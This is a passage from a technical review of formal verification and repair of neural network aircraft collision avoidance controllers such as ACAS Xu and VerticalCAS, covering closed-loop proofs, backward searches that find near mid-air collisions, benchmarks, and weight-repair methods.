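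After 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores, they had proven 90.3 per cent of the starting states safe. The share was around 75 per cent for intruders ahead and to one side, and 85 to 100 per cent elsewhere.

The remaining 9.7 per cent are undecided rather than unsafe. Turning is one reason proofs fail. When the ownship turns by 3 degrees, a square box of positions rotates relative to it, and the smallest upright box that contains the rotated square has sides about 5 per cent longer. If this happened every second for 20 seconds, the sides would become 2.7 times as long, even if every other step were exact.

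Some of these encounters, though, cannot be proved safe whatever the network advises. Clavière and colleagues allow the computer up to a second to work out each advisory, so the ownship flies straight for one second after detection. If the intruder is straight ahead and flying directly towards it, even a strong turn begun at the end of that second leaves the aircraft about 485 ft apart at their closest, which is an NMAC. Only a small share of the starting states are this close to head-on, but because of them no network could have reached 100 per cent.

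Star sets reduce the error from turning because they keep the relations between variables. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes each aircraft by its position and the two components of its velocity. In these variables, one second of turning at a fixed rate is a linear operation, so a star can follow it exactly. Converting them to range and angle for the network is still nonlinear. *Neural network verification methods for closed-loop acas xu properties* (Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) used star sets in NNV and nnenum to analyse selected encounters with the prototype networks. It concludes that such analysis is "becoming increasingly feasible", which is a much weaker claim than that the networks are safe in all encounters.

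Bak and Tran themselves worked backwards from collisions, and found encounters in which the prototype networks do collide.

### Checking a network against a proven rule

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) returns to the idea behind safeable regions, but follows the linear approximation with an exact check. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. Engineers can use it to prove that a control envelope is safe, where an envelope is a rule that defines which actions are allowed in each state without choosing between them.

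The introductory example is a car approaching another from behind. Suppose it closes at 20 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s², so it needs 20 m to avoid a crash. If it makes a decision every tenth of a second, it can coast when it is 25 m away, because 23 m will remain. At 21 m it has to brake, because coasting would leave only 19 m. If the car always keeps at least its braking distance from the car ahead, it will never crash, however long the trip.

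The condition that holds throughout, here that the gap is at least the braking distance, is called an invariant. If I(s) means that state s satisfies the invariant and C(s, a) means that the envelope allows action a there, the network N only has to satisfy

$$I(s) \;\Rightarrow\; C(s, N(s)) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

This is a property of single decisions, so there is no growing set of reachable states to track. Teuber and colleagues compared their method with closed-loop tools on a cruise control network. Even when they gave those tools only 0.009 per cent of the states, only NNV proved safety, and just for a tenth of a second.

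The conditions are difficult to check because they contain squares and products. Teuber and colleagues approximate the curves with straight lines, run nnenum, and then use an exact solver to test each region where nnenum finds possible counterexamples. The exact test is manageable because the network is linear within each region. The method is complete and can also list every region in which the network breaks the rule.

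For VerticalCAS, they took the envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proven safe. They covered intruders in level flight up to 8,000 ft above or below, with 6 to 40 seconds until the loss of horizontal separation:

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | – | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | Safe | – | 0.28 h |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
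| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

In one unsafe case, the system has told the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then advises a descent at the same rate, which leads to an NMAC six seconds later. A different advisory would have avoided the NMAC. The number of regions doesn't show how common such cases are, because a region can be very small.

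A network listed as "safe" in this table may still fail to alert when it should, because Teuber and colleagues ignore COC, as the original work on the envelope did. COC accounted for two thirds of the counterexamples in the study of safeable regions. The two safe networks also don't make the whole system safe, because as soon as one of them advises a descent at 1,500 ft/min, the next decision comes from a network that failed. Even these two networks had counterexamples in a less thorough check with climbing and descending intruders.

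VerticalCAS has now been both proven safe and shown to be unsafe, but not with the same networks:

| Study | ReLUs per network | Advisories checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, first proof | 100 | All | Safe |
| Julian and Kochenderfer, second proof | 125 | All | Safe |
| *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* | 270 | All | 3,957 counterexamples |
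| Teuber and colleagues | 270 | All except COC | Two networks safe, six unsafe |

The studies also start from different states. Both proofs by Julian and Kochenderfer begin 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation and cover only the states that can follow, though the second also lets intruders appear later, from far above or below. Teuber and colleagues require a correct decision in every state from which an NMAC is still avoidable, whatever the previous advisory. Some of their counterexamples may be states that an aircraft following the system's advice would never reach. These would still matter if the ownship detected an intruder late or the pilot responded slowly.

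## Searching backwards from collisions in the full system

Some of the VerticalCAS counterexamples may be states that no real encounter reaches. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu NNCS is Unsafe*, avoided this problem by working back in time from collisions. (NNCS stands for neural network control system.) They count a collision only if they can trace it back to two aircraft still outside the system's range of 60,760 ft. Their analysis covers all 45 prototype networks and every speed the networks accept. Finding an encounter that ends in an NMAC usually took less than a minute.

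The assumptions favour the system. Its sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory at once and turns at exactly the advised rate, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. A real system would have to handle much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

### Rounding the state before the network sees it

The method first changes the system slightly, rounding the state before each decision so that the network receives only the rounded values. With a 500 ft grid, if the intruder is 7,340 ft east and 1,210 ft south of the ownship, the network receives the centre of that grid square, 7,250 ft east and 1,250 ft south. The aircraft still move according to the exact state.

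Jia and Rinard had already used rounding to prove open-loop properties. A rounded network has a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run it on each one and check the output. This works for networks of any size or type. Rounding errors inside the network can't invalidate the result, provided the aircraft's computer does the arithmetic the same way.

With steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, each network has about 1.5 billion rounded states, or about 66 billion for all 45. By working backwards, the program only has to check states that could lead to a collision.

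### Stepping back from the collision

Only the relative position and heading of the aircraft matter, so Bak and Tran place the intruder at the origin, flying due east, at the moment of the collision. They then divide all possible collisions into pieces:

| At the moment of collision | Range | Step | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the ownship | Circle of radius 500 ft | 500 ft | 4 |
| Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 100 ft/s | 11 |
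| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 100 ft/s | 12 |
| Heading of the ownship | 360° | 1.5° | 240 |
| Last advisory | Five advisories | – | 5 |
| Vertical motion | Same altitude throughout, or converging | – | 2 |

This makes 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 pieces. A forward search would need far more, because covering the edge of the system's range would take nearly a thousand 500 ft squares instead of four.

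Each piece is a star set in eight dimensions, with two position and two velocity coordinates for each aircraft. The velocities in a piece form a slice of a ring. A star set can't represent the slice's curved edges, so the program encloses the slice in a five-sided figure, which adds speeds at most about 0.1 ft/s outside the intended range.

For a given advisory a, one second of flight multiplies the state s by a fixed matrix, and the inverse of that matrix takes the aircraft back:

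$$s_{t-1} = e^{-A_a}\, s_t$$

This step is exact. The program then has to check that the system would have issued advisory a in the earlier state. The advisory before that is unknown, so the program tries all five possible networks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intruder flies east at 1,000 ft/s and the ownship flies north at 200 ft/s. At the collision, the intruder is 0 to 500 ft west and 0 to 500 ft south of the ownship. If the last advisory was COC, then one second earlier the intruder was 1,000 to 1,500 ft west of the ownship, and between 300 ft south and 200 ft north of it. These positions fall into two grid squares, both centred 1,250 ft west of the ownship, one 250 ft south and the other 250 ft north. If N₁,₁ advises COC at the southern centre and strong right at the northern one, only the southern part can have led to this collision through N₁,₁. The program discards the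 northern part and takes another step back from the southern part.

The program cuts each set of states along the grid, so every remaining piece has a single advisory. This avoids the impossible flight paths that forward methods include. The search from a piece ends if no earlier state is left, which rules out that collision. It also ends if it reaches a grid square entirely beyond 60,760 ft, because it has then found a complete path from a valid start to the collision.

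### What the two theorems cover

Bak and Tran prove that if the search finds no valid start for any piece, the rounded system never has an NMAC under the assumptions above (the soundness theorem). They suppose that the search missed a collision and trace that collision backwards. Its last state lies in one of the pieces. At each step back, the search keeps the preceding state, because the network gave the advisory that leads from it to the next one. The search would therefore have reached the start.

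When the search finds a path, the program picks a starting point inside the set and simulates the encounter without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the original networks have failed. If they don't, the program halves one of the rounding steps and searches again. According to the completeness theorem, this process ends either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original system.

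In the practical case, a collision still happens if the starting state changes slightly. A region of starting states then leads to a region of collision states, and a small enough piece will eventually fit inside that collision region. For collisions that depend on one exact starting state, the proof relies on computers storing numbers with limited precision, and the search could take impractically long.

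A replayed collision shows that the original networks are unsafe, but a safety proof covers only the rounded system. The original network may give an advisory between two grid centres that it doesn't give at either centre. The proof would apply in flight only if the aircraft also rounded the network's inputs. Bak and Tran suggest this rounding as a route to certification, since a rounded network behaves like a large lookup table and usually performs only slightly worse.

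### Four encounters that end in an NMAC

The article includes second-by-second traces of four collisions, all without rounding. Two came from the search over all speeds and two from later searches over narrower speed ranges. The last column below shows what would have happened if neither aircraft had turned, calculated for this report from the starting positions and speeds in the traces. For the fast ownship, both distances are those when the aircraft lose vertical separation.

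| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Distance at last check | Closest distance if both fly straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 254 ft | 4,260 ft |
| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 498.5 ft | 56,000 ft |
| Turn as soon as in range | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 309 ft | 493 ft |
| Slower intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 471 ft | 75 ft |

Bak and Tran single out the tail chase as particularly concerning. The intruder comes from behind and to the left, and would cross the ownship's track about 13,000 ft behind it. At a range of 54,540 ft, the network advises weak right, which turns the ownship towards the side the intruder is heading for. The ownship keeps turning right for 54 seconds, through almost 90 degrees, and ends up in the intruder's path. This is an induced NMAC, which can occur even in a system with a good risk ratio.

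The fast-ownship case is another induced NMAC. On straight courses, the aircraft would pass 4,700 ft apart after 39 seconds, 36 seconds before losing vertical separation. Instead, the system turns the ownship right until it is flying alongside the intruder, and they are still close together when their altitudes meet. Bak and Tran thought the collision looked avoidable if the ownship had not turned right during the last few seconds. The trace supports this, since flying straight for the last seven seconds would have kept the aircraft at least 640 ft apart.

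In the third encounter, the network advises a right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the slow ownship still can't get clear. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. The second looks better, because the range was sufficient. If the ownship had made a weak right turn for 18 seconds and then flown straight, it would have missed the intruder by about 1,200 ft. Instead, it kept turning through a total of 102 degrees. None of the five existing advisories requires an aircraft to hold its heading, since COC leaves it free to manoeuvre.

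### A switch from left to right

The slower intruder was crossing from the right, on course for an NMAC, when the system began a weak left turn and held it for 86 seconds. Then, with the intruder 4,852 ft behind, the advisory changed to strong right, and 16 seconds later the aircraft were 471 ft apart. If the ownship had continued its weak left turn, the intruder would have passed about 700 ft away.

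At the moment of the switch, the angle θ to the intruder went from −179.29 to 179.39 degrees. The intruder's direction had changed by only 1.3 degrees, but θ jumped by almost 359 degrees because −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction. These values are at opposite ends of a network's input range, and nothing in the network's structure makes it give the same advice at both. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision.

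The table could also have switched at the same point, because the intruder had just moved from slightly right of straight behind to slightly left. A collision avoidance system may reasonably turn away from whichever side the intruder is on. The jump in θ doesn't always change the advice. In both the tail chase and the fast-ownship encounter, θ passes through 180 degrees and the advisory stays weak right.

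### A safety proof at very high speed

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran then limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With steps of 250 ft and 50 ft/s, this gave 16 × 4 × 24 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 3,686,400 pieces. The search found no valid start for any of them, which proves that the rounded system is safe at those speeds. The search took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

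This result is technically strong because it covers all 45 networks and any intruder speed up to 1,200 ft/s. It has little practical value for unmanned aircraft, because 1,000 ft/s is nearly 600 knots, faster than an airliner cruises. When the group lowered the ownship's speed range to 950–1,000 ft/s, the proof failed and the search led to the fast-ownship collision described above.

That collision is weaker evidence than the others. The aircraft are only 1.5 ft inside the NMAC limit, and the analysis appears to have used one set of networks at the wrong times. Bak and Tran list the sixth value of tau as 50 seconds, whereas the networks' sixth value is 40. The program did use 50, because in the trace it switches to the sixth network at 55 seconds and away from it at 35, the midpoints between 50 and the neighbouring values of 60 and 20. With the right value, different networks would have made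 ten of the decisions. They might have given the same advice, but even a small difference could move the aircraft by more than 1.5 ft. The part of the safety proof that deals with converging altitudes has the same problem. Encounters at equal altitude, including the other three collisions, use only the networks for a tau of zero and are unaffected.

Bak and Tran also tried the two fixed speeds from the HorizontalCAS proof, 200 and 185 ft/s, and proved the rounded prototype system safe in 60.6 seconds. If all 128 virtual processors were busy throughout, that is about two CPU-hours, roughly a hundredth of the 227 CPU-hours that Julian and Kochenderfer's forward analysis took. But the older proof covers HorizontalCAS without rounding.

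### How often random simulation finds a collision

To compare the search with simulation, Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of simulated encounters for each kind of vertical motion. Each batch had 1.5 million encounters, the same number as in the original tests of the single large network. They kept their ideal assumptions, started the aircraft just outside the system's range, and drew every angle and speed uniformly from all its possible values.

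At equal altitude, each batch contained 17.07 NMACs on average, about one in 88,000 encounters. With converging altitudes, the average fell to 0.07, about one in 21 million, because a collision also requires the aircraft to meet at the moment they lose vertical separation.

Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. One sentence in the article reverses the two, but the average speeds were 133.4 ft/s for the ownship and 997.8 ft/s for the intruder. At equal altitude, no simulated collision had an ownship faster than 452.3 ft/s, while the backward search found one with the ownship at 881.6 ft/s.

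The article gives 927.6 ft/s as the intruder's lowest speed in any simulated collision at equal altitude, compared with 390.1 ft/s in the backward search. The simulation figure is inconsistent with the article's other statistics, because speeds between 927.6 and 1,200 ft/s with an average of 997.8 can't have a standard deviation above 119, and the article reports 147.5. Either the simulations found somewhat slower intruders than the article states, or the spread was smaller.

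The networks are unsafe in the sense that collisions exist, but they prevent most of the collisions that would otherwise occur. From about 62,000 ft away, a circle of radius 500 ft takes up less than 1 of the 360 degrees in which the intruder could be moving relative to the ownship. If neither aircraft turned, about 3,850 of every 1.5 million encounters would therefore be NMACs. Checking for NMACs once a second would miss some of them, but even if it missed half, the collision rate with the networks would still be about 99 per cent lower.

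### Objections to the result

The preprint's title said that the closed-loop ACAS Xu system is unsafe. The version published at the NASA Formal Methods conference has a narrower title, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. These networks are not part of the standard, so none of the four collisions shows that an aircraft with the standard system would collide.

Even the narrower title may overstate the result, because it suggests that the compression is at fault. Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters with the early table, which is not public. If the table also turns the ownship into the intruder's path, the network reproduced the table's behavior accurately and the error is in the table's design. The decision diagrams that Boniol and colleagues made from later tables could provide a partial check, since each of the four encounters has only one intruder.

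Another objection is that the speeds are extreme. Three of the four intruders fly at roughly the speed of sound, and two of those meet an ownship flying about as slowly as a light aircraft coming in to land. Such pairs are rare, and the designers of the table had good reason to give them little weight. But the networks accept these speeds as inputs, and the encounter with the slower intruder involves speeds of only about 66 and 231 knots, which a drone and a turboprop airliner could easily fly.

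The analysis also checks for an NMAC only once a second. The collisions it found are still valid, because two aircraft 254 ft apart at a check are too close whatever happens between checks. But the safety proof is weaker, because an intruder closing at 2,400 ft/s crosses the whole 1,000 ft width of the danger zone in 0.42 seconds, which can easily fall between two checks. The proof covers every starting distance, so it usually includes a nearly identical encounter in which a check falls at the worst moment. But shifting the checks also shifts the system's decisions, so the two encounters may develop differently. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the starting sets would extend the method to continuous time.

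### A benchmark for closed-loop tools

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, turned the problem into a series of eight tests, T1 to T8. The easier tests fix most of the starting values and let one or two vary, while T8 lets everything vary. The intruder always starts just outside the system's range. To see how close each test is to the boundary of safety, they ran a million random simulations of each at equal altitude:

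| Test | What varies | NMACs per million, intruder flies straight | NMACs per million, intruder in a constant weak left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Position | 2,333 | 10,607 |
| T2 | Both speeds | 5,963 | 1,924 |
| T3 | Intruder's heading | 2,258 | 5,347 |
| T4 | Position and heading | 687 | 4,414 |
| T5 | Position and intruder's speed | 258 | 1,038 |
| T6 | Both speeds and heading | 22 | 1,067 |
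| T7 | Position and both speeds | 4 | 940 |
| T8 | All of these | 8 | 583 |

The article labels its figures both as percentages and as collisions per million. The table here gives them as percentages because a figure like 0.2333 can't be a number of collisions, and because the T8 result, taken as a percentage, roughly matches Bak and Tran's earlier simulations, which work out to 11 per million.

T3 fixes the intruder's speed at 695 ft/s, well below the supposed minimum of 927.6 ft/s in those earlier simulations, and random headings still produced over two thousand collisions. Simulation can therefore find collisions with slower intruders once someone knows where to search. The last column also shows how much the assumption of straight flight helps the system, since a constant turn by the intruder in T8 made collisions about 70 times as common, even without any attempt to collide.

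Sheikhi and Bak also propose harder variants, with position errors of 100 ft, weak turns of 1.3 to 1.7 degrees per second, delays of up to a quarter of a second, and a detailed model of an F-16 in place of the simple turning aircraft. They describe full verification of T8 as beyond current tools. The published networks cannot be proved safe on T8, because the simulations had already found collisions. A verifier could still prove smaller regions safe or map the unsafe ones, and doing this for the original networks without rounding is the open problem.

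Rounding works here because the networks have only five inputs, and Sheikhi and Bak warn that it may not suit controllers with more inputs. Other backward analyses don't round the state. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) and its successor for nonlinear systems, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), approximate the set of states that lead to a collision. Both cite Bak and Tran.

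Unlike the ten open-loop properties, the closed-loop version of ACAS Xu has not become a standard test. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify systems that change over time, used the same 12 neural network benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*; Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). VerticalCAS is the only aircraft collision avoidance system among them.

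The VerticalCAS test is also far smaller. The altitude difference starts within a band of 4 ft, the ownship descends at one of four rates, and the encounter lasts ten seconds. The aircraft must stay more than 100 ft apart vertically throughout. A violation is not yet an NMAC, because the aircraft are at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation. In 2026, the tool CORA proved that the requirement holds for the two slowest descents and found violations for the other two, assuming that the pilot always accelerates at the middle of the permitted range. With the least favourable acceleration, it could prove the requirement only for the slowest descent.

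## Repairing networks that violate their properties

Once a search has found a counterexample, the engineers have to change either the property or the network. Changing the network is known as repair. A good repair makes the property hold and disturbs the network's other outputs as little as possible. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* writes this as an optimisation problem:

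$$\text{minimise } J(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(N_w(x)) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } x \in X$$

w stands for all the network's weights and offsets, N_w is the network with those weights and offsets, and X is the property's input region. J measures the damage, for example as the training loss or the distance from the old weights. f is negative exactly when the output violates the property. For property 2, f is the highest of the other four scores minus the score of COC.

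Repair looks harder than verification, because a repair tool has to find weights that satisfy the property for every input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies repairs that change at most k weights. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, the problem is in a complexity class one level above NP, and the paper conjectures that it is among the hardest problems in that class.

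### Why adding counterexamples is not enough

Adding each counterexample to the training data with a corrected output and retraining may not fully repair a network, because a region contains infinitely many inputs and correcting one may leave its neighbours wrong.

The process can even go on forever. Suppose a model with a single parameter w computes w − x, and the output must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1. The smallest w that works is 1. The repair starts at w = 0, and each round sets w to the smallest value that fixes every counterexample found so far. A verifier that stops at the first counterexample might return 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2 without reaching it. The repair raises w to each of these values in turn, so w never reaches 1. If the verifier returned the worst counterexample instead, x = 1, the repair would finish in one round.

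*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* proves that repair with worst counterexamples always ends for linear models. For neural networks, it shows that repair may never end if the input region is unbounded. Whether it always ends for bounded regions, like those of the ACAS Xu properties, remains open. In practice, the risk of repair never ending seems small. On 34 ACAS Xu repair tasks, stopping the verifier at the first counterexample usually made repair faster, though it often took more rounds.

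### Retraining until a verifier finds nothing

*SpecRepair* describes a tool that alternates between searching and training. An optimiser looks for the input with the lowest value of f, and the tool adds a penalty for each counterexample to the ordinary training loss L:

$$L(w) + \sum_i \mu_i \max\bigl(0,\, -f(N_w(x_i))\bigr)$$

Each penalty weight μ starts at 1 and doubles whenever training fails to remove its counterexample. When the optimiser finds no more violations, the verifier ERAN checks the whole region. If ERAN finds another counterexample, training resumes. A successful repair therefore ends with a proof that the region contains no violations, which training alone could not give.

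The article compares SpecRepair with three earlier methods. nRepair, from *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020), changes the weights of a small number of neurons. DL2 adds logical constraints to the training loss but doesn't verify the result. Minimal modification uses Marabou to search for a small change to the weights that satisfies the property. Each method had three hours for each of the 36 tasks, 33 of which were on property 2.

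| Method | Tasks repaired | Agreement with original network | Average score error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 9.6 min |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 1,996 | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 6.0 | 3 h |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | – | 3 h |

The last three columns are medians. ERAN rejected 33 of DL2's 36 networks, which shows how little a penalty achieves by itself. nRepair solved one more task than SpecRepair and was much faster, but its scores are off by more than 1,500, the threshold in property 1. ACAS Xu adds up the scores for several possible states, so such errors could lead to bad advice even where the network ranks the right advisory first.

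*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that computes every input that violates the property, instead of searching for single counterexamples. Within each piece of the input region where the network is linear, the violating inputs form a flat-sided shape. The method adds the corners of these shapes to the training data, each paired with the nearest output that satisfies the property. If COC wrongly has the lowest score, 1.0, and the next lowest is 1.2, the nearest acceptable scores are 1.1 for both, plus a tiny step to break the tie. Training and analysis alternate until no violating input remains, so the guarantee covers the whole region.

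Yang and colleagues trained 45 networks with the public HorizontalCAS code, but with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each, like the prototype networks. Eleven violated at least one of three properties, and their method repaired all 11. Nine repairs took less than a minute and the slowest took 18 minutes. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points on one network and rose by up to 2.3 points on the others. No repair made a network violate another of the three properties, which they suggest may be because the properties' regions lie far apart.

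However, two of the three properties appear to be reversed. These networks choose the advisory with the highest score, but for an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft directly ahead, the printed properties forbid COC from having the lowest score. The original properties 3 and 4 do the same, but they apply to networks that choose the advisory with the lowest score. Here, the requirement allows a network to choose COC and forbids it from ranking COC last, where COC should be in this encounter. If the experiments used the properties as printed, they show that the method can enforce a requirement, but not that the networks became safer.

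### A weight edit worked by hand

Other methods calculate new weights directly. A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

Suppose the property requires y ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 3. At x = 3 the output is 3 − 4 = −1, so the network violates the property. The repair may change only the last layer's weights, so the output becomes y = (1 + a)h₁ + (−2 + b)h₂.

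The hidden neurons still switch at 0 and 1, whatever a and b are, and between those points the output is a straight line. If y is not negative at 0, 1 and 3, it can't be negative anywhere between them. The infinitely many conditions reduce to three:

$$0 \ge 0, \qquad 1 + a \ge 0, \qquad -1 + 3a + 2b \ge 0$$

These are linear in a and b, so a linear programming solver can find the values with the smallest total change |a| + |b|. The solution is a = 1/3 and b = 0, which makes the first weight 4/3.

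Now add another property, that y is at most −1 for every x from 4 to 5. The original network satisfies it, but the repaired one doesn't:

| x | Original | Repaired for the first property | Repaired for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 5 | −3 | −1.33 | −2 |

Including both properties in the calculation gives a = 1 and b = −1. This repair satisfies both properties, but it requires a total change of 2 instead of 1/3. Changing even one weight also altered the output for every positive x, so a small change to the weights can have large effects.

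The result is also exactly at the limit, so if the computer stores 4/3 as 1.33, the output at x = 3 becomes −0.01 and the property fails again. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* notes that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and round them afterwards. A practical repair therefore needs some margin, and the verifier should check the rounded network.

Editing an earlier layer is harder because it changes which inputs activate later neurons. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) avoid this with a decoupled network, in which one set of weights determines which neurons are active and another computes their values. Editing one layer of the second set then changes the output linearly, so linear programming works as before.

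The difficulty is the number of corners. A five-dimensional box has 32, and each linear piece of the network inside the box adds more. *SpecRepair* states that PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, can handle only two-dimensional regions for networks the size of ACAS Xu's. Such a repair might cover every distance and angle to the intruder at one relative heading and one pair of speeds, but this slice has no volume in the five-dimensional region of property 2.

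Another option is to repair the network at specific inputs. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) changed the last layer of an ACAS Xu network to correct chosen sets of misclassified inputs. The correction is guaranteed at those inputs, but not at the inputs between them.

### Patches that act only inside the region

A repair can also leave the original weights alone. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, present PatchPro, which adds a separate small network as a patch. An indicator checks whether the input lies in the property's region X:

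$$F(x) = \begin{cases} N(x) + P(x) & \text{if } x \in X \\ N(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tool trains the patch P to minimize an upper bound on how badly any input in the region could violate the property. A bound of zero proves that no input in the region violates the property. If training stalls, the tool splits the region in half where the bound is worst, as a verifier would. An earlier method, ART, trains the network's own weights against a similar bound.

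Chi and colleagues compared five methods on property 2 and 35 of the prototype networks. They gave each method 500 counterexamples per network and then tested it on 5,000 others. They also measured how often the repaired network disagreed with the original on 5,000 test inputs:

| Method | Given counterexamples fixed | New counterexamples fixed | Disagreement with original | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
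| CARE | 95.8% | 95.5% | 13.4% | 20 s |
| PRDNN | 100% | 97.3% | 88.8% | 4 s |
| REASSURE | 100% | 92.2% | 85.1% | 9 min |
| ART | 100% | 100% | 5.2% | 17 s |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 21 s |

CARE adjusts the neurons it finds most responsible for the errors, but it offers no guarantee. PRDNN and REASSURE, which makes local patches, fixed every counterexample they were given but did not fix some new ones, so their guarantees in this test did not cover the whole region.

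The disagreement figures for those two methods are suspiciously high, since guessing one of the five advisories at random would disagree with the original only 80 per cent of the time. In the same article, REASSURE caused no loss of accuracy on networks that classify handwritten digits, at least where it finished in time. A possible explanation is that Chi and colleagues define a network's answer as the output with the highest score, which in the prototype networks is the worst advisory. The column may therefore count changes in which advisory ranks last.

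According to ReluVal's results, at most 34 of the networks whose previous advisory is a turn violate property 2, but Chi and colleagues report 500 counterexamples for each of 35. They may have tested a slightly different property. PatchPro's developers also made the comparison themselves, so the ranking needs an independent test.

PatchPro's zero disagreement is largely a result of its design, which switches the patch off outside the region. If the 5,000 test inputs were drawn evenly from the whole range, only about one of them would have fallen in that region. For images, the tool can also assign patches to other inputs, which would remove the guarantee that outputs outside the region stay the same.

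The design also has drawbacks. Each ACAS Xu patch was as large as the network it repaired, so 35 patches would add nearly 1.9 megabytes to the original 2.4. The scores can also jump at the edge of the region. If an intruder sped up from 59 to 61 ft/s, the patch would switch off, and the advisory could change for that reason alone.

### Property 2 is an easy target

Most of these results concern property 2, which only forbids ranking COC last. A few lines of conventional code could enforce it at run time. Whenever an input lies in the region and COC ranks last, the code would swap the score of COC with the second-highest score. Suppose the scores are:

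| | COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| After | 8 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

The network now satisfies property 2 at this input, but weak left still has the lowest score, so the aircraft makes the same turn. This is true for any five different scores, because the swap never involves the lowest one. When the system knows the state exactly and faces one intruder, a perfect repair of property 2 can therefore leave every advisory unchanged, including the needless alert that made the violation worrying.

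Unlike property 2, properties 7 and 8 restrict which advisory the network gives, so a repair has to change the advice somewhere. They also require proofs over much larger regions. In the comparison in *SpecRepair*, no method repaired property 7 on N₁,₉ or property 8 on N₂,₉, and none could make N₂,₉ satisfy properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 together. The high success rates therefore come from property 2, which matters least to the aircraft's behaviour.

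### Measuring what a repair breaks

Someone repairing a HorizontalCAS network can compare it with the public tables. *SpecRepair* did not have the early ACAS Xu table, so it had to measure accuracy against the original network's outputs at evenly sampled inputs. This measure penalises any change to those outputs, even one that corrects a mistake and brings the network closer to the table.

Even with 99.5 per cent agreement, one input in 200 gets a different advisory, and the percentage doesn't show where those inputs are. The region of property 3 is so small that an even sample of a million inputs would probably miss it, so a repair of property 2 could break property 3 without a visible loss of accuracy.

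Verification can detect whether a repair has broken other properties. Changing a network's weights invalidates every earlier proof about it, but the fastest verifiers now take only seconds per property on the original networks. Checking all the applicable properties again after each repair would therefore take little time, provided the repaired network is no harder to verify. Yang and colleagues did this for their three properties. A patch confined to one input region requires less checking, because proofs about inputs outside that region remain valid.

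### Repairs and aircraft motion

None of these studies tested a repaired collision avoidance network with the aircraft in motion. Correcting a single decision may not prevent an NMAC. Bak and Tran found a tail chase with 54 seconds of right turns, in which forbidding only the last turn might be far too late. Changing an earlier turn would alter the rest of that encounter and possibly many others.

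*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method for repairing controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. ReachECO follows all reachable states forwards until some of them become unsafe, then looks for a different action in the cell where the failure occurred. If no action there helps, it goes back one step and looks for an action that stays safe for one step longer. It keeps going back until it finds a repair or reaches the start.

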